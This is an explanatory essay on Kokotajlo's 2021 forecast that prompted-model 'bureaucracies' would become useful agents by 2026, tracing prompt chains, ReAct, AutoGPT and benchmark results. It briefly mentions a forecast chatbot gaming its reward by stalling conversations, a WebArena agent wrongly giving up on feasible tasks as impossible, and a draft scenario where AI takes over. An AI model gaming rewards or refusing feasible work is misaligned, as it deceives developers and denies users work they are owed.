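# The 2021 prediction of agent bureaucracies built from prompted language models

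## The 2021 forecast and what it said about agents

*What 2026 looks like* is a story about the future of artificial intelligence, told year by year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies long-run dangers from AI, published it on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. The story covers computer chips, propaganda, chatbots and other topics, including agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a job of many steps with little help from a person. Kokotajlo expected programmers to build agents by joining many calls to a language model into larger structures, which he called "bureaucracies". He expected these to disappoint for some years and then become useful assistants by 2026.

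He wrote the piece for a workshop on vignettes, concrete short histories of how AI might develop. He wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and continued year by year. He argued that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, which he wanted to avoid. He admitted in the text that some of his guesses looked implausible even to him and that he kept them because he had no better ones. He later told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had not been confident of every item, and that anyone who tells a whole story will get many things wrong that a few targeted claims would avoid.

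After the 2021 forecast, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and resigned in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. By the time of that interview, he had gone on to found the AI Futures Project and lead the writing of *AI 2027*, a later scenario in the same form.

The story stops at 2026 because he found 2027 too hard to write. In a comment on *What 2026 looks like*, posted after ChatGPT came out, he explained that when he wrote the story his median date for very powerful AI was about 2029, and that AI systems take over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027. He added that the trends he had built the story around already pointed that way. So the method was a little less purely forward-looking than the introduction suggests, because the year-by-year guesses rested on a view that progress would be fast and that the useful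 assistants of 2026 were a stage on the way to much more powerful AI.

### What a language model could do in 2021

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, which are called parameters. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, and an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of them.

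A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model as input. Prompts became important with GPT-3, the model that writers on this subject had in mind in 2021. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They tested it with prompts that contained only an instruction, an instruction and one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many.

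The parameters stayed the same throughout. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this technique in-context learning. It puts the task description and examples in the input instead of retraining the model. Kokotajlo used the term "prompt programming" for getting a model to do a job this way, by writing its input text.

Two other methods change what a model does by altering its parameters. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a particular task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Brown and colleagues. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries something, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In the 2010s, RL produced strong game-playing programs that could pursue a goal over many moves but had none of a language model's general knowledge.

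GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and write short news articles that human judges had trouble telling from real ones. It did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests and on ANLI, a set of problems about whether one statement follows from another. Its context window, the text it could take into account at one time, was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. Its output was also inconsistent. In discussing misuse, Brown and colleagues noted that if a disinformation bot wrote coherent posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%, its operator would still need a person to filter the output, which limits how far the operation can grow. Legitimate uses would also need someone to check the output, which limits their growth in the same way.

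Businesses had still found uses for GPT‑3. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), a company announcement from March of that year, reported more than 300 applications and an average of 4.5 billion generated words a day. One customer used the model to summarise feedback from shoppers, another to answer questions from a news archive, and a third to write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality film. In each case the model produced text and a person handled the next step. OpenAI offered one feature that went slightly further. It searched a customer's documents, put the relevant passages into the prompt and then called the model. This feature was a very short program built around a prompted model, and it was on sale five months before Kokotajlo's post.

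### The claims, year by year

Kokotajlo introduced his bureaucracies in the entry for 2022 with two example tasks. In the first, a user types "Buy me a USB stick", and the assistant searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. In the second, the user asks for a personal website like the ones professors have and provides files to build it from. Each task corresponds to a skill. The "smart buyer" skill would be a small bureaucracy inside a larger one that takes in the user's command and activates the right skill. The commercial hope was that a working app would generate a lot of data, which developers could use to train better models.

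Both errands are easy for a person but were well out of reach for a model like GPT-3. To buy the stick, a system has to turn the request into a search, navigate several shop pages, remember the prices while it reads the reviews, choose, and pay, and a mistake at the last step costs money. The website requires some judgement about what an academic's page normally contains, and the professor's papers would be many times too long for GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

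The table lists the claims about agents in *What 2026 looks like* alongside its claims about the underlying models, because Kokotajlo's explanation of the agent claims depends on the model claims.

| Year | The models | The programs and agents that use them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Several companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that also handle images and video. They fine-tune them to answer questions and to chat. | The first prompt programming libraries and the first bureaucracies appear. People dream of general-purpose assistants. The apps are not yet very useful. |
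| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and take a year to train. Going further looks hard. | Many new apps, and a lot of venture capital. Most of the apps do not work yet; some do, which keeps the rest going. |
| 2024 | Nothing substantially bigger. Companies fine-tune and compress the models they have. | Some of the apps that failed in 2023 start to work. Systems still get "distracted", and for most tasks nobody can get them to do "OK all the time". |
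| 2025 | Models already have trillions of parameters, and size has gone out of fashion. | Developers run models for longer inside bureaucracies before taking an answer. They also train whole systems by RL, and one plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. |
| 2026 | Bigger models, with longer training on more games. | Assistants do serious economic work and earn money. Personal assistants and chatbots merge. World GDP growth has not yet sped up. |

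The 2024 entry explains the mechanism in the most detail. Kokotajlo wrote that a forward pass resembles an intuitive reaction, "a snap judgment based on loads of experience rather than reasoning". One snap judgment is not enough to plan a purchase, so some bureaucracies produce a running stream of text in which each forward pass leaves "notes-to-self" for the next, and many quick reactions add up to something closer to thought. In the story, this works less well than people had hoped, even after fine-tuning. Impressive demonstrations are easy to produce, but dependable performance is hard to achieve because the stream wanders off in a silly direction and ends in gibberish.

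The other failures forecast for 2024 are mild. The systems make dumb mistakes, and when one pursues the wrong goal, it is obvious. In Kokotajlo's example, developers reward a chatbot for long conversations, and it starts stalling to prolong them. The developers notice and change the reward.

In the forecast, the problem is solved in 2025 through work on Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate, form alliances and break them. Developers use a large pretrained model as a component of a larger system, "a bureaucracy but with lots of learned neural net components". They then train the entire system by RL, with large numbers of human opponents so that it does not learn to beat only other AIs. Meanwhile, specialists look for better bureaucracy designs, largely by trial and error. In 2026 the same technique, now applied to more than games, gives assistants the persistence they had lacked, and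 they can finally do what people dreamed of doing with GPT-3 in 2021.

The story is not entirely consistent about model size. The largest model of 2023 has half a trillion parameters and 2024 brings nothing substantially bigger, yet in 2025 models "already" have trillions. Kokotajlo then says the success of 2026 took "bigger and more advanced models", although making models bigger had stopped being the exciting thing to do a year earlier. He may have meant that models kept growing while attention moved elsewhere, but it is unclear how much of the improvement he credited to larger models and how much to the new training.

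### The argument inside the story

Kokotajlo wrote the forecast as a story and did not argue for it. When Collier asked how he had arrived at his predictions, he said he had started from the technology of the day and looked for the obvious next step at each stage. In his account, models that predict text well lead to models that generate it, and these become chatbots. Chatbots then learn to produce a lot of text before answering and to search the web. Later, one agent calls another and a third reviews the work.

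This sequence is neater than the one he published. In the 2021 text, the bureaucracies come first, in 2022, and certain bureaucracies produce the notes-to-self. The original wording is a better guide to what he predicted than his memory of it five years later. The 2021 text's case for expecting useful agents by 2026 can be stated as the following premises.

1. A prompted model can do small pieces of work. GPT-3 already summarised, classified and answered questions on the strength of a prompt, so this premise had good evidence behind it in 2021.

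2. Code can join the pieces into a whole job. This is the idea behind the smart buyer. It assumes that jobs come apart into pieces a model can do one at a time, and that errors in one piece do not ruin the next.

3. Early systems disappoint because the model loses the thread. Plenty of other things could hold an assistant back, such as websites that block automated visitors, high running costs, or users who will not hand over a credit card. Kokotajlo put the weight on distraction.

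4. Bigger models and training the whole system cure this. He mentioned the same two remedies in his entry for 2023, where "true believers" think self-driving cars would work if the networks were far larger or could crash a hundred thousand times while learning. There, neither is affordable. A botched web page costs much less than a crashed car, which may be why he expected the cure to reach software assistants first, though he did not spell this out.

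5. Running systems longer replaces enlarging models as the main source of gains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the general technique inference-time scaling: developers let a model use more computing power to write intermediate steps before its final answer. They credit it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also report that larger training runs continue to improve models, so "replaces" is the most exposed word in this premise.

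6. The result by 2026 is a useful assistant. Kokotajlo gave no success rate and named no test. What he offered as a standard was that assistants would "finally work for various serious economic tasks", and the two errands from 2022.

The sixth premise could turn out true even if some of the others fail. If a single large model with only a thin program around it had learned to shop and build websites by 2026, Kokotajlo would have been right about the assistant and the date but mostly wrong about the bureaucracy. Conversely, elaborate structures of prompted models could have become common without becoming dependable enough to trust with a purchase. The fourth premise matters most here because it covers both larger models and the training of whole systems, and neither requires programmers to keep designing the structure by hand.

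## What counts as a bureaucracy of prompted models

In the third footnote of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo defined a "bureaucracy" as code that involves several functions, each of which prompts a big pretrained neural network and returns the network's output. A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and gives back a result. For example, a programmer could write a function called `get_price` that prompts a model to pick out the price on a shop's web page. The rest of her program could then use it like any other function.

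Kokotajlo's definition leaves open who chooses the order in which the functions run, whether developers may train the network for its job, and whether one function that runs fifty times counts as several. This mattered little in 2021, when hardly any such programs existed. Developers have since built several kinds of system out of repeated model calls, and how accurate the forecast looks depends on which of them count as bureaucracies.

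### The smart buyer as a program

Kokotajlo described the smart buyer only in words. Here is one way to write it as a program. The functions in capitals prompt the model, and everything else is ordinary code.

```
def smart_buyer(request, budget):
    query  = WRITE_QUERY(request)
    pages  = web_search(query)[:5]
    offers = [READ_OFFER(page) for page in pages]
    offers = [o for o in offers if o.price <= budget]
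    notes  = [SUM_UP_REVIEWS(get_reviews(o)) for o in offers]
    choice = CHOOSE(request, offers, notes)
    if MATCHES(request, choice) == "yes" and checkout_total(choice) <= budget:
        return buy(choice)
    return ask_user(request, offers)
```

Each function in capitals is little more than a prompt. READ_OFFER might contain an instruction to give the product, price and seller, along with two worked examples and a blank for the text of the page. The program keeps the first five search results, so it calls the model at most 13 times: once to write the query, five times to read offers, up to five times to summarize reviews, once to choose and once to check.

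The model makes the decisions that need some grasp of language. It picks the search terms and works out which number on a page is the price when the page also shows last month's price and a delivery charge. It sums up the reviews, picks an offer and judges whether the offer is what the user asked for. The code decides how many pages to read, enforces the budget, makes sure a check comes before the payment, and hands the job back to the user if the check fails. Leaving the arithmetic to the code is sensible because it compares two numbers correctly every time. If READ_OFFER misreads a price of $49.99 as $4.99, the comparison with the checkout total stops the purchase.

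The weak point is that the programmer has to anticipate everything. If the shop requires the buyer to open an account first, or the cheapest offer is a pack of ten, the program has no code to handle it. The purchase can also be a bad one even when every call does its own job properly. For example, the program could buy a counterfeit stick because no function checks the seller.

Developers often call a program like this a workflow, which means that the code fixes the order of the steps. An agent works differently:

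```
def agent(request):
    history = [request]
    while True:
        action = NEXT_ACTION(history)
        if action == "stop":
            return history
        history += [action, run(action)]
```

In this design, only one function prompts the model. It receives everything that has happened so far and returns the next action, such as a search, a click or a purchase. Ordinary code carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the function again. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, made this design famous. If a shop requires the buyer to open an account, the model has that page in its input and can try another shop, even though nobody planned for this case. The model can also pay without comparing prices, because no code prevents this.

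A chain of thought needs even less code. The program calls the model once, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Given the text of five offers, the model might list them, compare the prices and choose one. It cannot fetch a page or pay for anything unless other code does it. A multi-agent system needs more code, because it runs several agent loops, each with its own history, and passes messages between them. One agent might collect offers and choose one, while another reviews the choice without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

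### Where the idea came from

The idea of solving a hard problem by combining many small pieces of thinking is older than GPT-3. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, proposed a training scheme called amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI assistant, and works out an answer from the replies. Developers then train the assistant to give that answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved assistant. Christiano wanted a safe way to train AI on questions that are too hard for one person to judge. The scheme assumes that hard questions can be split into parts that someone can answer separately, which is known as factored cognition. Ought, a research organisation, set out to test this assumption.

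Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had doubts. In a critique that MIRI published in 2018, he recalled asking Christiano what a large collection of small agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and route questions to one another by phone number, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Kokotajlo used the same phrase in 2021 without citing anyone, but he probably took it from this exchange.

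Yudkowsky's objection applies to the premise that code can combine small pieces of work into a whole job. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn as far as algebra by evening, and then vanish. He asked how a chain of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. He thought they could do it only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be split up, and that he hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

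The smart buyer avoids most of this difficulty, but only because shopping is a familiar job. No single call covers the whole job, but the programmer understood it when she wrote the code. If nobody knows how to lay out a job in advance, the programmer can't build that understanding into a workflow. An agent loop handles such jobs better because the model receives the whole history at each call and can change the plan. The objection is therefore strongest against bureaucracies whose structure a person has fixed, and much weaker against a single model that receives the whole history of its work.

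GPT-3 made the idea easy to try. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a forum user described getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, a method that solves a problem by first solving a smaller version of it. One instance of GPT-3 was prompted with examples of someone taking the first number off a list and writing down what remains. Another was prompted with examples of adding a number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the total correctly went from 9 to 12 to 16 to 21. The user passed the outputs from one instance to the other and twice had to ask again after a reply that did not answer the question.

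The individual instances were unreliable. In earlier attempts, the adding instance answered 5 for 0 plus 4, and 1,241 for 115 plus 23. The user nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked, and two readers reported trouble getting similar results. Another commenter worried that the demonstrations people share will tend to be those where it is hardest to see how much of the work a human did by writing the context. The same worry applies to the smart buyer, because the person who wrote those ten lines had already worked out how to shop.

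Kokotajlo described his own version in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which was online by early March 2021. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and the post is about what people could build if computers were a trillion times faster. In one of his five designs, the public writes a giant library of prompted functions for an imaginary GPT-7. One function breaks a vague question into concrete ones, another picks the most plausible option from a list, and another scores a text for accuracy from 0 to 10. Other functions search Google and click on web pages. Developers then fine-tune the model on the library so that it can use the functions and write new ones.

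In this design, larger functions call smaller ones. For example, a fact-checker splits a text into paragraphs, extracts the claims, writes a search query for each one and compares the results with the claim. A function that writes articles can call the fact-checker as one of its steps. Kokotajlo called this design a "chinese-room bureaucracy". Its ultimate form is an agent that runs continuously, makes plans, leaves notes for its future self and perhaps carries a text file of its goals, which he called a mission statement.

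He proposed to find good bureaucracies by a kind of artificial evolution. Developers would generate 50,000 of them, run each one for 100 million calls, copy those that did best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. He estimated the cost at about 10^35 floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. GPT-7 has 10^17 parameters, and he allowed six operations per parameter for each token. The calculation is then

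6 × 10^17 × 10^8 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.5 × 10^35,

which matches his estimate only if each call handles a single token. A call that reads a shop page would handle thousands, so the search would cost thousands of times more than he allowed.

A reviewer of the post complained instead that Kokotajlo had described how much computing went in and left readers to imagine what came out. The reviewer said people could already run the same search with GPT-3 on a smaller scale, with about 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run, and asked why nobody had. Kokotajlo replied that he could have argued more for his designs, for example by explaining how this one combines the strengths of neural networks with those of traditional software. That is a good argument for the smart buyer, where code handles the budget and the model reads the reviews, but it gives much less reason to think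 that a bureaucracy becomes more intelligent as it gets bigger.

Collier asked Kokotajlo whether people were working on bureaucracies in 2021, and Kokotajlo did not remember. At least a few people were, because his March post links to a demonstration of prompted functions and to a project that was building more of them. The forecast's prediction that the first libraries and bureaucracies would appear in 2022 was therefore fairly safe.

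### How the word changed its meaning

The August 2021 footnote describes bureaucracies more narrowly than the March post does. In the March post, a model in a bureaucracy could choose which functions to call, write its own functions, and train on new data as it went. The footnote mentions only functions that prompt a network and return its output.

The forecast then uses "bureaucracy" more broadly in two ways. The stream of notes-to-self in the 2024 entry need not involve several prompted functions. In the 2025 entry, developers train the whole system, so its structure is no longer just what a programmer writes down.

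By 2026 Kokotajlo was using "bureaucracy" in yet another sense. In the interview with Collier, he used it for the last step in his sequence, agents that call and review one another, so a chain of thought by itself no longer counted. He also called it basically the same concept as an agent framework, though that term is broader, since many agent frameworks run only one agent. He listed "really large bureaucracies" with many agents working together among the changes that *AI 2027* describes.

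The meaning of an informal word in a story can easily change like this, but the change makes the forecast harder to score. A sympathetic reader can pick whichever meaning fits what happened, and an unsympathetic reader can pick one that doesn't.

### Three readings and some hard cases

On a strict reading, close to the footnote, a bureaucracy has at least two functions with different prompts. People write the functions and the code that joins them, and the structure does not change while the program runs.

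On a broad reading, a bureaucracy is any system in which several runs of a model produce intermediate text that the model or the code uses to reach the result. The text has to be intermediate because a model runs once for every token it writes, so otherwise GPT-3 writing a news article would count as a bureaucracy.

The entry for 2025 supports a definition that requires training. Under this definition, a bureaucracy consists of several model calls, or several components that can each do something useful alone, and developers train it on how well the whole job turns out. The evolutionary search in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* would not meet this definition by itself, because it can choose between structures without changing the networks inside them.

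| Case | Strict | Broad | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smart buyer above | Yes | Yes | Only if developers train the model on finished purchases |
| One long chain of thought | No | Yes | Only if each forward pass counts as a call |
| A vote over eight samples | No | Yes | Not usually, because the vote comes after training |
| One agent loop with tools | No | Yes | Yes, if training covers whole runs |
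| A coding agent that starts subagents | Not usually | Yes | Yes, if training includes the subagents |
| A mixture-of-experts model | No | No | No |

In a vote over eight samples, a program prompts a model with the same question eight times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and takes the most common answer. This doesn't count under the strict reading because it uses only one prompt. If the program instead prompted the model to pick the best of the eight answers, it would count, because that would be a second prompt. The two programs are nearly the same, so not much should depend on whether voting counts.

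The strict reading excludes the agent loop, because the loop has only one prompted function and the model chooses the order of events. Yet Kokotajlo clearly had such loops in mind, since the ultimate bureaucracy of the March post was one. The strict reading is still useful because it isolates the part of his idea that required programmers to design a structure.

A coding agent that starts subagents looks most like a bureaucracy in the everyday sense. The main agent might start one helper to search the files and another to run the tests, and each reports back. Such a system usually doesn't count under the strict reading, because the model sets the number of helpers and their instructions during the run. If the developers wrote code that sends every change to a reviewing agent with its own prompt, that part of the system does count.

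A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers train the experts and the router together, so Kokotajlo's phrase "lots of learned neural net components" would literally describe the model. But all of this happens inside a single forward pass. An expert turns one list of numbers into another that means nothing outside its own network, and it can't be given a task or write notes. This is why the definition requires components that can do something useful alone, as the separate models in Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, could.

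The choice of reading matters most for long chains of thought, because developers train reasoning models by RL to write them. A reader can combine the stream of notes from the 2024 entry with the training from the 2025 entry and conclude that a reasoning model is a trained bureaucracy, but going by the footnote, or by what Kokotajlo said in 2026, it is one model that has learned to think for longer. The second reading seems closer to the truth, because a bureaucracy differed from a better language model in its structure of calls, and nobody has to design such a structure for a reasoning model. Kokotajlo can still claim credit for predicting the notes-to-self, which he described separately and in some detail.

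The readings also require different evidence. On the strict reading, the forecast is right only if the useful assistants of 2026 depend on structures that people designed. To show this, someone would have to remove the structure, run the same model in a plain loop, and get clearly worse results, since a product can include such a structure without depending on it.

Under the broad reading, the forecast could hardly fail. No model can search for a USB stick, read the results and pay for it in one reply with no intermediate steps, so any assistant that can run this errand counts as a bureaucracy, and confirming the forecast mostly shows that such assistants exist.

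The trained reading is riskier for Kokotajlo and a better test of his foresight, because it would fail if developers trained models only to write good single answers and left everything else to hand-written code. It is also harder to check. Two assistants can behave alike even if one learned from whole runs and the other only from separate replies, so the evidence has to come from what developers publish about their training.

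The fairest approach is to judge each entry by the meaning it had when Kokotajlo wrote it. The strict reading applies to the apps of 2022 and 2023, and the trained reading applies to 2025 and 2026. The notes-to-self of 2024 should be treated as a separate claim.

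## Prompt chains and AutoGPT, 2022 to 2023

Researchers began testing chains of prompts within months of Kokotajlo's forecast. In the first experiments, a person could check every step. By the spring of 2023, programs such as AutoGPT ran all the steps on their own and failed at most of the tasks people gave them. These systems provide the first evidence on two premises of the forecast: that code can combine small tasks done by a model into a whole job, and that early systems disappoint because the model loses track of the task.

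### Chains with a person in the middle

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) defined chaining as splitting a complex task into steps, running a language model separately for each step, and feeding each step's output into the next. They borrowed the idea from crowdsourcing, in which an employer breaks a job into small tasks for many online workers.

In one of their examples, the task is to turn blunt feedback about three problems with a presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When they put the whole task into one prompt, the model wrote an impersonal paragraph without concrete suggestions for all three. Their chain used one prompt to extract the problems, another to suggest improvements for each, and a third to combine everything into a paragraph. This is a bureaucracy even on the strict reading, because people wrote several different prompts and fixed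 their order in advance.

To test whether chains help, the researchers recruited 20 employees of a large software company, none of them a machine-learning specialist. Each participant either rewrote the feedback or made at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Everyone did their task twice, once with a ready-made chain and once with an ordinary text box, and the researchers varied which came first. Both versions used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, about as capable as GPT-3.

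Two judges compared each participant's two results without knowing which was which, and they preferred the chained result 85% and 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chain 6.0 and the text box 3.6 for helping them think the task through. For how much control they had, they rated the chain 6.2 and the text box 4.5. They took 14.6 minutes on average with the chain and 12.4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

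Since the model was the same in both conditions, the gain must have come from the structure and from what people did with it. With the text box, participants often reran the same prompt, hoping for a better result. With the chain, 77% of their edits refined text that the model had written, compared with 41% in the text box. A participant who saw a useless suggestion could delete it before the last prompt turned it into part of the paragraph. So the study supports the premise that code can join pieces of model work, but only when a person repairs the pieces along the way, which is help that Kokotajlo's smart buyer was not supposed to need.

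### ReAct and LangChain

*ReAct* (2022) introduced a way to prompt a model so that it alternates between reasoning and acting. Suppose A is the set of actions an agent can take, such as searching or clicking, and L is the set of all possible pieces of text. ReAct lets the model choose from the combined set:

Â = A ∪ L

At each step, the model can therefore act or write a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but the program keeps it in the prompt for later calls. For example, the model might write that it still needs a delivery date, search for one, get a page of results, and write another thought about them. These thoughts closely resemble the "notes-to-self" that Kokotajlo forecast for 2024.

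To set up such an agent, a person only had to write a few worked examples, with thoughts alongside the actions, and put them in the prompt. But *ReAct* described prompting as giving the model only limited support for reasoning and acting, and reported promising early experiments with fine-tuning.

It is less clear why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined it on tasks including AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The gains there came from worked examples that closely resembled the task at hand, not from alternating thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, could hurt performance. If this holds more widely, the person who wrote the examples did much of the problem-solving, a concern also raised about the GPT-3 demonstrations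 of 2020.

In October 2022, Harrison Chase released LangChain, a library of ready-made code that programmers can use in their own programs. It supplied prompt templates, ways to pass a model's output into the next prompt, and connections to tools such as search engines. Programmers could use it to write something like the smart buyer without building each part from scratch. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a paper about testing AI assistants, lists LangChain alongside two similar libraries from 2023, MiniChain and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. LangChain is a clear example of the "prompt programming libraries" that Kokotajlo predicted for 2022.

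### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wanted a program that could pursue a long-term goal without constant human help.

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.

2. The program builds a prompt from these. It adds some rules, a list of available commands and the format that the reply must follow. The commands include searching the web, opening a page, writing a file, running code and finishing the job.

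3. The model replies with thoughts and a command. The thoughts contain its reasoning, a short plan and some criticism of its own work. The command names one action and supplies the details, such as the words to search for.

4. The program shows the command to the user and asks for approval, unless the user has switched this off. It then carries out the command.

5. The program adds the reply and the result to the history. It also saves them in a long-term memory, together with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

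6. For the next call, the program sends the goals and rules again, along with as much recent history as fits and a few saved entries whose embeddings resemble the latest messages. The cycle repeats until the model chooses the command to finish.

AutoGPT is therefore an agent loop, and it is close to the continuously running agent in Kokotajlo's post of March 2021.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI at about the same time. It used three prompts in a fixed order. The first carried out the task at the front of a queue, the second proposed new tasks based on the result, and the third sorted the queue by priority. BabyAGI therefore fits the strict reading of "bureaucracy" better than AutoGPT does, although the model still wrote the tasks.

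The first version of BabyAGI could only write text. If a task was to find five shops that sell USB sticks, the "result" was a list that the model generated from its training data, and some or all of it could be made up. The task queue could also grow faster than the program emptied it. If each finished task leads to two new ones, a queue of one task grows to eleven after ten are finished.

### How a run goes wrong

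Users often found that AutoGPT repeated the same steps or drifted from the task they had given it. The following invented run illustrates how this can happen even when the model makes sensible choices.

A user asks an agent to find a 64 GB USB stick for under $15 and put it in a shopping basket. The program can send and receive a total of 8,000 tokens per call. The goals and rules take up 1,500, and the program reserves 1,000 for the reply, which leaves 5,500 for the history. Each step adds about 900 tokens, so the history has room for six. When it is full, the program drops the oldest step.

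| Call | What the agent does | What comes back | Earlier steps in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "64 GB USB stick" | Links to five shops; the user adds, "It has to be USB-C" | None |
| 2 | Opens shop A | $12, but with the older USB-A plug | 1 |
| 3 | Opens shop B | A test to keep out automated visitors | 1–2 |
| 4 | Opens shop C | $14, USB-C, out of stock | 1–3 |
| 5 | Opens shop D | $19, USB-C | 1–4 |
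| 6 | Opens shop E | A login page | 1–5 |
| 7 | Saves the prices to a file | The file is saved | 1–6 |
| 8 | Searches for "64 GB USB stick" | The same five links | 2–7 |
| 9 | Opens shop A | $12, with a USB-A plug | 3–8 |

At call 8, the prompt no longer contains the first search or the user's remark about the plug. It lists five unsuitable shops, so searching again is reasonable. At call 9, the first visit to shop A has also dropped out of the prompt, so the agent opens shop A's page again as if it were new. The stick there meets every goal still in the prompt, so the agent adds it to the basket, and the user gets the wrong plug.

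If shop A had been out of stock instead, the agent would probably have moved on to shop B and gone through the whole list again. It could have kept doing this until the user noticed.

The long-term memory might have prevented this, but it searches by similarity, and most of the run consists of shop pages about USB sticks. The saved entries that best match the latest shop page are therefore likely to be other shop pages. The file doesn't help either, because the agent saved the prices but not the requirement. A more careful programmer could have added the user's remark to the list of goals, which the program sends every time. A longer context window would at least have postponed the problem, though in later experiments long runs also failed for other reasons.

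### What the tests of 2023 measured

Mialon and colleagues tested AutoGPT on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One question is how many participants a US government website lists for a particular clinical trial on acne. The answer is 90, and the person who wrote the question needed eight steps and eight minutes to find it. Each question has one short correct answer, and a program checks responses against it. Level 1 questions usually take at most five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either.

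| Who or what answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per question (Levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

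AutoGPT added very little to GPT-4. Its scores work out to about 22 correct answers out of 466, compared with about 20 for GPT-4 alone. It answered more of the easy questions than GPT-4 alone but almost none of the harder ones, and it took longer than a person. Mialon and colleagues write that AutoGPT disappointed even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 without plugins, but their table shows it scoring slightly higher at that level.

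The paper suggests that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 might explain some of its poor results, and it calls for a new test. The original test was probably fair, though, since one of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT.

Scores on GAIA have risen a lot since. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported 40.53% on the test questions for a system called Omne, which it said put the system in first place at the time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% for an agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, but only on the 165 questions whose answers are public. That score is therefore not directly comparable with AutoGPT's, and the answers may have been in some newer models' training data. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise, though, because Omne did nearly as well on the questions with hidden answers as on those with public ones.

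The tasks in *WebArena* (2023) are closer to Kokotajlo's errands. Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site where programmers share code. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding the best-rated ergonomic chair or posting a question to a forum, and checked whether the agent achieved the right result. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students succeeded on 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average.

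The agent's most common error was giving up. The prompt originally included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, since some of the tasks were. With that instruction, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored 11.70% overall. Removing it raised the score to 14.41%, so the results depended noticeably on the wording of the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports 10.59% for the best GPT-4 agent, probably from an earlier version of the WebArena paper.

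GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues generated many of the tasks from templates by changing the details, and GPT-4 completed every version for only four of 61 templates. The weaker GPT-3.5 more often made up answers, repeated actions that didn't work or ran out of steps.

WebArena remains in use, but researchers have questioned its tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) claims that many of them are impossible, citing the human success rate of only 78%, and uses WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of 165 checked tasks. The human success rate is weak evidence for this claim, because Zhou and colleagues found that half of the failures among the students tested came from misread instructions or incomplete work, such as giving a name when the task asked for a name and an email address. Results on the full set and the smaller one are not directly comparable.

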